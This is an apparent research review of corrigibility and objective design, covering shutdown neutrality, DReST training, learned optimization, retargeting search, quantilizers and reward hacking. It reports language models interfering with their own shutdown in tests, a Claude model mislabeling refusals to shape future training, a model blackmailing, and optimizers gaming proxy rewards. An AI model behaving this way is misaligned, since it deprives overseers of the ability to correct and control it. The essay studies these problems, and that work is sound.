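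An earlier theorem of Thornley's helps explain why he gives up ordinary preferences. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. An agent that satisfies these assumptions and expects to achieve more by staying on will seemingly favor preventing shutdown. Critics have disputed several of the assumptions.

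From POST and some further conditions, Thornley derives a property he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the robot delivers 20 parcels if it is shut down at noon and 60 if it is shut down in the evening, and the two are equally likely. Blocking the button would lose it one parcel either way but raise the chance of an evening shutdown to 90%. An ordinary planner blocks the button, because that raises the expected number of parcels from 40 to $0.1\times 19+0.9\times 59=55$. A neutral robot doesn't, because blocking leaves it with fewer parcels for both lengths, 19 instead of 20 for the short shift and 59 instead of 60 for the long one.

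By the same reasoning, the robot would block the button if doing so happened to save enough time for an extra parcel in either case. Because it is neutral, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to stay on longer, but it also has no reason to protect the button.

An ordinary objective slot can't hold such preferences, because it gives every plan a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked. The planner would need a separate score for each length and a way of choosing that ignores how likely each length is. The proposal also applies more directly to shutdown than to changes in the objective. If the owners change the formula at noon and the robot works until evening either way, the day is the same length with or without the change, so the robot may still prefer the day without it.

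The experiments so far have trained policies rather than planners. They use a reward, DReST, that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. This trains the agent to vary the length at random while still pursuing its goal at whichever length it chooses. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) found that simple agents in small grid worlds learned to do both.

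*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to larger networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On new tasks, the grid-world agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for both usefulness and neutrality between lengths. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with a conventional reward. Both language models scored 1.00 on both measures, but four other language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality.

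In a harder test, the language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened, a situation their training hadn't covered. Before DReST training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. Afterward, the figures were 0.30 and 0.23. The share of prompts on which interfering was the most likely choice fell from more than half to about 1% or less. But Qwen would still interfere about three times in ten, so looking only at each model's most likely choice would make the problem seem solved when it wasn't.

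### Changing a trained policy

The policy robot from the warehouse has no explicit objective to edit or protect, so its owners have to retrain it to change its behavior. It doesn't compare possible futures, so it never calculates that retraining would lead to a worse one.

The agent can still learn to avoid interruption. Suppose an engineer sometimes stops a robot during training. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, evaluates each action by what the robot actually did next, so it may assign a low value to places near the engineer. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, evaluates each action as if the robot will always act optimally afterward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that Q-learning agents therefore behave as if nobody will ever change their software. Everitt and colleagues more cautiously suggest the same contrast between Q-learning and some versions of SARSA.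 So two policies trained on the same score could react differently to an engineer, and nobody could tell by reading the score.

A policy that understands training could resist more deliberately. Claude Mythos Preview came close to this when it mislabeled other AIs' refusals so that future models wouldn't be trained out of refusing. It was protecting future models rather than itself, but a trained preference still led it to interfere with training meant to remove that preference from later models. Nobody had given it that preference as an explicit objective.

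Retraining can also appear to succeed without changing much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, stopped blackmailing after retraining but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. Editing a planner's formula is reliable, because the planner uses the new formula to score its very next plan. But if the planner has foreseen the edit, its owners may have difficulty reaching the formula to change it. They can test for this in advance by giving a copy of the planner a made-up scenario in which a technician is due at noon, and checking whether it chooses a different plan for the morning when the technician is coming to change the formula.

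## Can other goals arise inside an agent whose objective is written down?

When the warehouse owners change the robot's objective formula, they change only how its planner ranks plans. If the robot also has a learned policy, world model and critic, those stay the same, and each could push the robot toward goals the owners never wrote down.

Suppose a policy suggests 16 plans and the planner picks one of them:

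$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,\{a_1,\dots,a_{16}\}}\Big[R\big(\hat s(a)\big)+Q\big(\hat s_T(a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the formula that the owners wrote in the slot. Training produced everything else, including the world model and the critic. The world model predicts the course of events $\hat s(a)$ for plan $a$, and the critic supplies $Q$, its estimate of what will follow the last predicted state $\hat s_T(a)$.

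### Most of the plan comes from the policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Picking the best of 16 plans adds at most 4 bits, because halving 16 four times leaves one.

That is a small part of the information needed to specify a plan. If the robot makes 20 moves and has five options for each, there are about 95 trillion possible plans, and specifying one takes about 46 bits. The planner supplies at most 4 of those bits, and the policy supplies the rest, partly by chance.

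When the planner picks from 16 suggestions, it can also make any kind of plan at most 16 times as common as it was among the policy's suggestions. If the policy learned in training to keep the robot near its charger, but the best plan by the owners' formula is on the far side of the building, the planner can't choose that plan unless the policy suggests it.

| Share of suggestions that cross the building | Chance that at least one of 16 does | Suggestions needed for a 95% chance |
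|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 2,995 |

The planner still has some control. If even one suggestion crosses the building and scores higher than the rest, the planner chooses it. The policy therefore mainly determines what nearly all its suggestions have in common and what the formula doesn't score. A planner that repeatedly adjusts its plans adds more than 4 bits. V-JEPA 2 starts from random actions and has no policy to influence it in this way.

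Staying near the charger could be a habit, or it could be a goal in a stronger sense. The owners can find out which by moving the charger. A robot with a habit will keep circling the old spot, while one with a goal will follow the charger and find new ways to stay close to it. The second robot is more worrying because it can pursue its goal in situations that its training never covered.

### What the critic and the world model can add

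The critic can preserve an old goal after the owners have replaced it. Suppose the robot spent months unloading trucks, so its critic rates positions near the loading dock 2 points higher than distant ones. The owners then change the formula to give one point for each restocked shelf. A plan that restocks three shelves and ends in a distant aisle scores 3. A plan that restocks two and ends at the dock scores 4, including the critic's 2 points, so the robot chooses it and restocks one fewer shelf.

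The robot in this example pursues a mixture of its new job and its old one because its critic is out of date. Retraining the critic under the new formula would fix the problem. Byrnes fears that a powerful agent would search for mistakes in its critic, but nothing in this example does that.

A world model's predictions can steer the robot. If the model wrongly predicts collisions in the west aisle, the planner will avoid that aisle, and the robot will never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Overly optimistic predictions don't last as long, because the robot acts on them and collects data that contradicts them.

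Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network trained directly to predict reward has to predict well, even where a bad prediction would have led to better behavior. The same reasoning applies to a world model trained directly to predict what will happen. If engineers instead trained it on how well the robot performs, it could learn to exaggerate the danger of collisions because that makes the robot careful. Its predictions would then contain a preference, though the owners would still think of them as forecasts.

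Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that predicting people makes learned optimization more likely. People pursue goals, so a network that predicts them well probably has to represent how they search for ways to get what they want. It could then use the same machinery to make its own decisions. Predicting shelves and parcels requires little of this machinery, but predicting the warehouse staff might require it. This was speculation in 2019, and the paper offers no experiment to support it.

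### Does built-in search discourage learned search?

Training selects a network for its behavior and only indirectly for its goals. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both goals earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two goals would lead it to different places. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching a network's learned objective to its training objective inner alignment. Matching the training objective to what people want is a separate problem, called outer alignment.

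The inner problem arises only if the network searches for something in the first place. To show when training would produce such a network, the paper offers a deliberately simple model. Let $P$ be the total optimization, in bits, that goes into training, and $N$ the number of different situations the network must handle, each of which needs its own behavior. The network can do $x$ bits of search for itself at the moment of acting, and it costs $f(x)$ bits of training to make it capable of that. Training then favors

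$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right].$$

Tuning behavior in advance has to cover all $N$ situations, but a search at the moment of acting deals only with the current one. An extra bit of search is therefore worthwhile if it takes less effort than $N$ bits of training. Doing its own search is very useful for a robot that works in a thousand different buildings, and much less so for one that drives a single fixed route.

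Hubinger and colleagues suggest that engineers could reduce this pressure by building search into the system themselves. A hand-written planner that already searches "might decrease the benefit" of a network learning to search.

The formula doesn't establish even that much, because the best value of $x$ doesn't change if the planner adds a fixed number of bits to every decision. The conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that learned search would mostly repeat the planner's work, or that search brings less benefit the more of it an agent already has. Both assumptions are plausible for the robot as a whole, but they are less convincing for the policy, because a planner that chooses among the policy's 16 suggestions does better when the policy has searched ahead before making them.

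A slot's second advantage, in their account, is that engineers can write the objective themselves or train a network to predict it, instead of hoping that training on behavior instills the right one. But they add that a learned objective is still underdetermined in situations unlike the training data. In the warehouse, this problem could affect the learned critic but not the written formula.

Chess offers some evidence on whether built-in search prevents a network from learning to look ahead. The engine Leela Chess Zero combines a hand-written tree search with a trained policy network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the policy network without the search, using a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. On a set of chess puzzles, the probe identified the best move two turns ahead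 with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied moves further ahead. His main test replaces the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. If the network then assigns the right move a lower probability, its activity on that square mattered. Counting both players' moves, he found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in the network, although the probe for the seventh was only a little better than one trained on a random network. The network also seemed to evaluate more than one line of play, since disrupting the squares used in one line often led it to choose the other.

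So the network learned to look ahead even though the engine around it already searches. Engineers may have encouraged this. AlphaZero, which Leela resembles, trains its policy to match the moves its search settles on, and looking ahead is a good way to predict those moves. LeCun's proposal similarly trains a policy to imitate the planner. Neither chess study compares Leela with a similar network trained without search, so they can't show whether built-in search makes learned look-ahead more or less common.

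The network chooses its move in a single pass through 15 layers, and its look-ahead seems to reach only to about the seventh move. Looking ahead to find good chess moves is also what the engine's designers want it to do.

### Retargeting the search

Some researchers see learned search as an opportunity. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines having tools good enough to understand the inside of a trained network. He assumes that the network has a general search process that can accept different goals, and that it has internal concepts that correspond to things people care about, such as what a user intends. Engineers would then find the search process and the concept they want, and make that concept the goal of the search. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

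The procedure would in effect let engineers set a trained network's internal goal directly. Wentworth claims that it therefore "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem". He concedes that engineers would still have to choose the right goal, and he wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. They might also have to repeat the procedure during training, before a partly formed search process could do harm.

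If his claim holds, an agent built with a slot from the start should have no inner alignment problem either. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave a reason to doubt this in the comments. Search is too slow without heuristics (rules of thumb for where to look), and good heuristics depend on the goal, so anyone who changes the goal may have to change the heuristics too.

Shah's example was A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* examines places in order of the number of steps taken to reach them plus a heuristic's estimate of the steps remaining. Suppose the robot is in a long, straight aisle with the loading dock ten squares to the east. The owners change its goal to a shelf ten squares to the west, but the heuristic still estimates the distance to the dock.

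The goal in the slot is correct, but the heuristic still contains the old goal, so every square on the way to the dock has a total of 10, while the first square to the west has a total of 12. The search therefore examines all ten squares to the east before any to the west. It examines about 30 squares before it finds the shelf, compared with 11 if the heuristic had matched the new goal. If the robot has time to examine only 20, it never finds the shelf, and if it has to move anyway, its estimates favor going to the dock.

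Wentworth replied that a system can generate its heuristics automatically by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. He thinks many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In the aisle, the robot would measure the distance to the shelf instead.

That works well for finding routes, but much less well for a critic that has learned from months of records which situations tend to turn out well for one job. Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with evaluations designed for winning. If someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, its search would still run, but its evaluations and stored endgames would be of little use.

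Shah also doubted that good plans come mostly from search. He could imagine a system that considers ten plans, or even a million, and picks the best, but he thought "most of the action is in which plans were generated in the first place". Picking the best of a million plans adds at most 20 bits, less than half the bits in the 20-move plan.

Shah and Wentworth had partly been imagining different systems. Shah had in mind a network that is a single search for a single goal, and he saw no reason for training to keep the heuristics in such a network general. Wentworth was thinking of a search routine that a larger system calls repeatedly for smaller problems, and he wanted to redirect only the outermost call. He argued that people work like this. An office manager may have to find housing for 13 people one day and settle a complaint from the neighbors the next, and can search for a way to do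 either.

Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it did, but he expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role. He doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human's search, even with full access to the person's brain. Wentworth thought retargeting a human would basically work but would produce someone quite unlike a normal human, because most people act mostly from habit.

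The planner is the outermost call, and the warehouse owners can redirect it by editing one line. Shah's objection concerns everything that helps the planner, including the policy that suggests plans and the critic that scores the states they end in. If those networks learned under the old formula, the owners should retrain them under the new one, which removes some of the advantage of replacing an objective in seconds. Wentworth's claim is right about the edited line but too strong for the robot as a whole.

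### Agents that learned to plan

Researchers need three separate findings to show that a trained network inside an agent has developed a goal that competes with the agent's written objective. They must show that the network plans, that it has a goal separate enough from its other knowledge that changing the goal would redirect the planning, and that this goal conflicts with the written objective. They have made the most progress on planning.

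Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. The agent has no built-in planner, world model or slot for a written objective, but its network has memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move.

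The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions looked like a plan, with connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned one that led nowhere. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plan they read from the network became more accurate.

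A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also tested whether the plan affected the agent's actions. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the network's activity to represent the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They did this in 200 levels where the agent walks the route and another 200 where it pushes a box along it. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

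| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With untrained probe | Box goes the long way | With untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison figures varied widely between untrained probes, but the trained probes did better in every column. The agent acts on a plan it builds internally.

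An agent can have a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. Their agent, which had the same design, had a plan that let them predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. It paced in circles at the start of some levels, apparently to gain time to improve the plan. But they found no sign that the network gave each plan a value and compared them, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense.

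A year later, an overlapping team studied the same network in more detail. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of its 96 memory channels store parts of the plan. A "push right" channel, for example, might be active on every square where the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more plan channels than other channels, the researchers also erased 37 plan channels at random, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

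They also worked out how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights extend a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along the path and erases it so that another path can take its place. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers used this knowledge to get an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

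Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist, and that this network is one. They regard the activity in the plan channels as a learned measure of value, which differs slightly from the reward. The game deducts 0.1 points per step, but the channels don't represent the length of a path. The agent usually prefers the shorter of two paths only because a shorter path connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer path.

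The evidence for planning is strong. Whether the network has an objective of its own depends on how broadly "objective" is defined. Hubinger and colleagues require an objective to be explicitly represented, but the network's preference for short paths is a side effect of how the paths grow. The difference from the reward is also harmless, because an agent that sometimes walks a few extra steps still acts to solve the puzzle its trainers gave it.

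### Looking for a goal to change

Sokoban is a poor place to look for a separable goal, because the goal is always the same. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes experiments in Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-style game. The player has to gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and stay alive, so an agent has many possible goals and reasons to switch between them. The agent was a network with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

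The first approach was to look for the current goal in the network's activity. Probes could predict which goal the agent was pursuing, but probes given only the contents of the game screen did equally well, because what a player should do next is often obvious from the situation. Adding the patterns the probes found to the network's activity didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

The second approach was to change the agent's weights. The experimenter trained the agent further with a different reward, such as one that counts only killed cows, and used a penalty to keep the weight changes small. The experimenter then copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough to make the original agent do as well at the new goal as the retrained one.

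On the post's cautious reading, this apparent retargeting probably happens because the copied weights strengthen reactions the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow. Each goal seemed to have its own weights, and the experiment revealed no shared location where one could insert any goal. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes that can be partly redirected, but no long-range reasoning that anyone could aim at a new goal.

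A linear probe can detect only information that the network stores in a simple form, so failing to find a goal doesn't prove that none is there. The agent is also tiny, and the post suggests that agents based on language models might be easier to redirect because their training text covers nearly everything people could want. For Craftax, though, the evidence goes against Wentworth's assumption that a capable agent will have a general search process that can be given a new goal.

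The post also mentions an older study in which Mini and colleagues (2023) examined a maze-solving agent. Part of its network represented a feature that only partly matched the true goal, and changing that representation changed what the agent did. This comes closer to a separable goal that differs from what the trainers wanted. But the agent had no slot for a written objective, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a planner were also choosing by one.

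### A planner that depends on its policy

An older study of MuZero suggests that the robot could become useless if its owners tried to escape the policy's influence by removing it and letting the planner consider every kind of plan. MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind with most of the parts discussed here, including a built-in tree search, a policy that suggests moves, a critic, and a learned world model.

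The agent has no separate objective that people can edit, because its world model also predicts the rewards. Training teaches this model to predict rewards, values and likely moves, but not what the game will look like. Training therefore does little to make the model represent anything that doesn't affect the score. If the warehouse robot had this kind of world model and its owners later wanted to penalize noise, the model might make no predictions about noise for the new formula to score.

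*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far MuZero's predictions can be trusted. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the video game Breakout. From each sampled situation, they listed every possible sequence of four or eight moves and compared the total reward the model predicted with the true total. The model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to make.

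In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better behavior that the same agent learned later. A planner can't find better behavior by searching if its world model doesn't predict that the behavior is better.

To see how much the search depends on the policy, He and colleagues gave every move equal weight instead of using the policy's suggestions. They also removed the critic so that the results would depend on the world model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model of the game. When they restored the policy's suggestions, planning beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

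Besides saving time, the policy therefore keeps the search among moves like those the agent has made before, where the world model is most accurate. He and colleagues studied one program in three fairly simple environments and warn against generalizing to systems trained in other ways. V-JEPA 2, for instance, works without a policy, although it plans only one action ahead.

The result also matters for replacing an objective. He and colleagues never changed the goal, but a new goal would normally require new behavior, where this kind of world model is least reliable. If the owners switch the robot from unloading trucks to restocking shelves, the planner may have to choose between familiar plans that suit the old job and unfamiliar ones whose results it can't predict well. The robot could keep acting as if its goal were still to unload trucks, only because its world model covers nothing else.

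### Has anyone shown a conflict?

None of these experiments shows a learned goal that conflicts with an objective written in a slot. The Sokoban and Craftax agents have no slot. Leela and MuZero have built-in search, but the studies of them found look-ahead and inaccurate predictions, not rival goals. The Claude judges that mislabeled refusals did have a trained aim that conflicted with their instructions, but those instructions were in a prompt, and no planner used them to score the judges' answers.

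A direct test would need an agent with a real slot for its written objective and trained networks around it. Engineers could keep the objective fixed, swap in policies with different training histories, and compare the plans the agent chooses. He and colleagues made a similar change when they removed MuZero's policy, but they measured only how well the agent scored. A lower score can't show that a policy has a rival goal, because a planner also scores worse when the policy's suggestions are merely poor.

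The engineers would have to look at what the plans have in common apart from the score. If the robot stays near its charger with one policy and not with another, the first policy is influencing the outcome. The engineers could then move the charger, make the detour to it longer, or block the usual route. A policy with a fixed habit would soon propose useless plans, while one with the goal of reaching the charger would find new routes, and the planner would accept its plans as long as they delivered enough parcels.

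## Can the objective stay readable while the optimization is made weaker?

The warehouse owners could keep their formula and have the planner optimize it less strongly. Marklund and colleagues proved that some small amount of optimization can be better than none, but their theorem doesn't specify how much. Other researchers have proposed specific rules to replace "take the plan with the highest score", some with guarantees.

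### Choosing at random from the best few

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as an experienced worker, would choose each possible plan. It ranks these plans by the written formula and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, favoring plans the worker would choose more often. If $q=1$, it imitates the worker. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, it approaches a planner that takes the highest-scoring plan the worker might ever choose.

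The rule limits harm that the formula doesn't mention, even if nobody knows what that harm is. Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the worker chooses plan $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the worker's choices multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most $1/q$. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that plan $a$ does, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

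Suppose one in 1,000 of the worker's plans leads to a serious accident, and $q=0.01$. The chance of an accident from the quantilizer's plan is then at most $0.001/0.01=0.1$. The risk is that high if every dangerous plan ranks in the top 1%, because dangerous plans then make up a tenth of that group. A planner that always takes the top score could choose a dangerous plan every time. But one accident in ten plans is still far too many, so the guarantee is useful only if the worker is far safer than the owners need the robot to be.

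Quantilizing also helps with the software fault described earlier, which adds 20 undeserved points to one plan in 1,000. A planner that took the best of 1,000 plans got an average true value of 1.4. With $q=0.01$, a tenth of the quantilizer's choices are faulty plans and the rest are very good, so the average true value is about 2.4. A faster processor doesn't change this, because the quantilizer still picks from the same top 1%.

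The cap that limits harm also limits how often the quantilizer chooses an excellent plan. If the worker would think of such a plan once in a million tries, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers methods that make an agent optimize less strongly and rejects them as an inefficient way to improve safety, because they restrict all of the agent's planning, harmless or not. The paper is more favorable to shortening the agent's planning horizon, which is like giving the warehouse robot eight one-hour jobs. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which training over short horizons, combined with people's approval of each step, prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step exploits.

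### Where does a trusted distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but searching hard for the "best" apple could turn up the rotten one. The comparison depends on someone having already assembled a good heap, and the paper then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

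The heap can also be good on average without being a safe one to select from. In Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the true value of a plan is $U+I$, where $U$ is the written score and $I$ is everything the score leaves out. Suppose $I$ averages at least $-k$ over the worker's plans and never exceeds $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U+I]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

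If the formula omits only harms, $c$ is zero and the last term disappears. If it also omits benefits, that term can be large. For example, 99% of the worker's plans might do one point of unrecorded good, such as leaving an aisle tidy, while 1% do 99 points of unrecorded damage, so the average unrecorded effect is zero. If the damaging plans are also the top 1% by the formula, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ chooses only those plans and does 99 points of damage each time, the most the bound allows. Carey shows that imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee if nothing limits the benefits or harms that the formula omits.

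He tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car got points for being far to the right, so a trained optimizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In another, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, so the optimizer made it fall over. In the third, the optimizer trapped a pinball between two bumpers and scored indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring recordings of people playing. By the true measure, they beat the optimizer in all three games, but one clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at $q=0.01$. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only game the guarantee covered. One reason may be that the quantilizers had little to learn from, since 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

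It isn't obvious how to build a quantilizer into a large neural network either. In an online discussion at Forethought, a proponent of training AIs to be risk-averse said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A program can approximate one by drawing, say, 1,000 plans from a policy that imitates workers and picking one of the ten best at random. But that policy is itself a trained network, and its plans can be trusted only to the extent that it imitates the workers accurately.

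Limited selection doesn't make a dangerous base distribution safe. Choosing from the top 1% takes only about 6.6 bits of selection, which adds little optimization to a worker's ordinary plans. But if the base distribution consists of random computer programs and $q$ is small enough to pick out a short one, the selected program might itself search hard. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about power-seeking also covers quantilizers, so choosing at random among good plans doesn't remove the tendency they describe.

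### Small departures that add up

A robot makes many choices in a day, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the robot quantilizes three decisions separately with $q=0.01$, it can make a particular combination of the three up to a million times as common as it was among the worker's choices. The total harm still grows by at most a factor of 100 if each decision does its own harm, but this guarantee does not hold when the harm comes from the combination.

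In one thought experiment, an AI buys or sells a share every minute. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the result as a program. Each trade is ordinary, since a random trader would make the same one half the time. But the AI could choose its trades so that the whole sequence is the code for a dangerous AI, which a random trader would essentially never produce.

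The robot can avoid this by quantilizing whole sequences, but it will score somewhat lower. Suppose it makes two decisions, each with options scored evenly between 0 and 1, and keeps the top eighth. If it treats the decisions separately, it averages 1.88 points out of 2 but can make a harmful pair of choices up to 64 times as common. If it ranks pairs of choices instead, it can make a harmful pair at most 8 times as common, but it averages 1.67 points.

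### Paying to depart from normal behavior

A penalty for departing from a base policy is more flexible than a fixed cut-off, because the agent can depart further when doing so raises its proxy reward enough. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out when such a penalty stops an agent from exploiting its proxy. They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal in ordinary behavior. In typical traffic, for example, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a controller that maximizes average speed blocks the highway's on-ramps, which speeds up the cars already on the highway and leaves everyone else waiting. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that earns less true reward than the base policy would.

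Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure all gains over that policy in standard deviations. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when the new policy makes rare situations much more common. Rearranging gives their theorem:

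$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left[\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right].$$

The theorem applies to a quantilizer making a single decision, for which $\chi^2$ is at most $1/q-1$. The results below assume that scores follow a bell curve and that $r=0.9$.

| Fraction kept | Proxy gain | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.50 |
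| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −1.86 |

The quantilizer that keeps the top 1% might still do very well, and it will if the errors also follow a bell curve. But a correlation of 0.9, which would make most designers confident in their formula, is not enough on its own to rule out the quantilizer doing worse than the worker.

The chi-squared divergence also registers dangers that the more common KL divergence misses. In the earlier example, where a process makes enormous errors once in a hundred tries instead of once in a million, the KL divergence is only 0.08, while $\chi^2$ is about 100. (The theorem doesn't apply to that example, because its errors have infinite variance.)

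What the penalty compares also matters. Developers usually compare the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can fail in a simulation of a diabetes patient, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Each dose is only slightly smaller than the base policy would give, so no single action looks unusual, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize differences in how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The table gives median true rewards from their experiments, where higher is better.

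| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training without a penalty made every result much worse than the base policy's. In the glucose task, the new penalty recovered most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have produced. In the pandemic task, it recovered about a tenth of that improvement, so a penalty can severely limit capability when the base policy is poor.

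These figures are for the penalty strength that the researchers found gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have little need for a proxy. Designers could use the theorem to estimate a suitable strength in advance, but only if they knew $r$, which also depends on the true reward. They could estimate $r$ by asking people to judge a sample of ordinary behavior, which is far easier than judging every strange plan an optimizer might find. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition using robust optimization, a family of methods designed for the worst case.

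### Aiming for enough

The owners could also ask for about 20 parcels instead of as many as possible. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a planner for goals like this. The user names several quantities and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an aspiration. The planner never combines the quantities into a single score. In the paper's shopping example, an agent has to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro apiece, and it has no reason to drive the price down to nothing.

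For a single quantity, the method is fairly simple. The robot picks any action, such as tidying an aisle, and uses its world model to work out which expected totals it could still achieve. Suppose these range from 0 to 18 parcels for the shift. That is below its target of 20, so it looks for an action that would put the range above 20, such as starting deliveries immediately, which gives 22 to 30. It chooses between the two with equal probability, aiming for 18 if it tidies and 22 if it delivers, so its expected total is 20. It repeats the procedure at every step with its updated target.

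Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any achievable aspiration if it has suitable reference policies for that aspiration, an exact world model with finitely many states, and no way to return to a state it has left. The guarantee also covers only averages. A robot that delivers 40 parcels on half its shifts and none on the others fulfills an aspiration of 20 per shift, so they suggest also preferring actions that reduce the variation.

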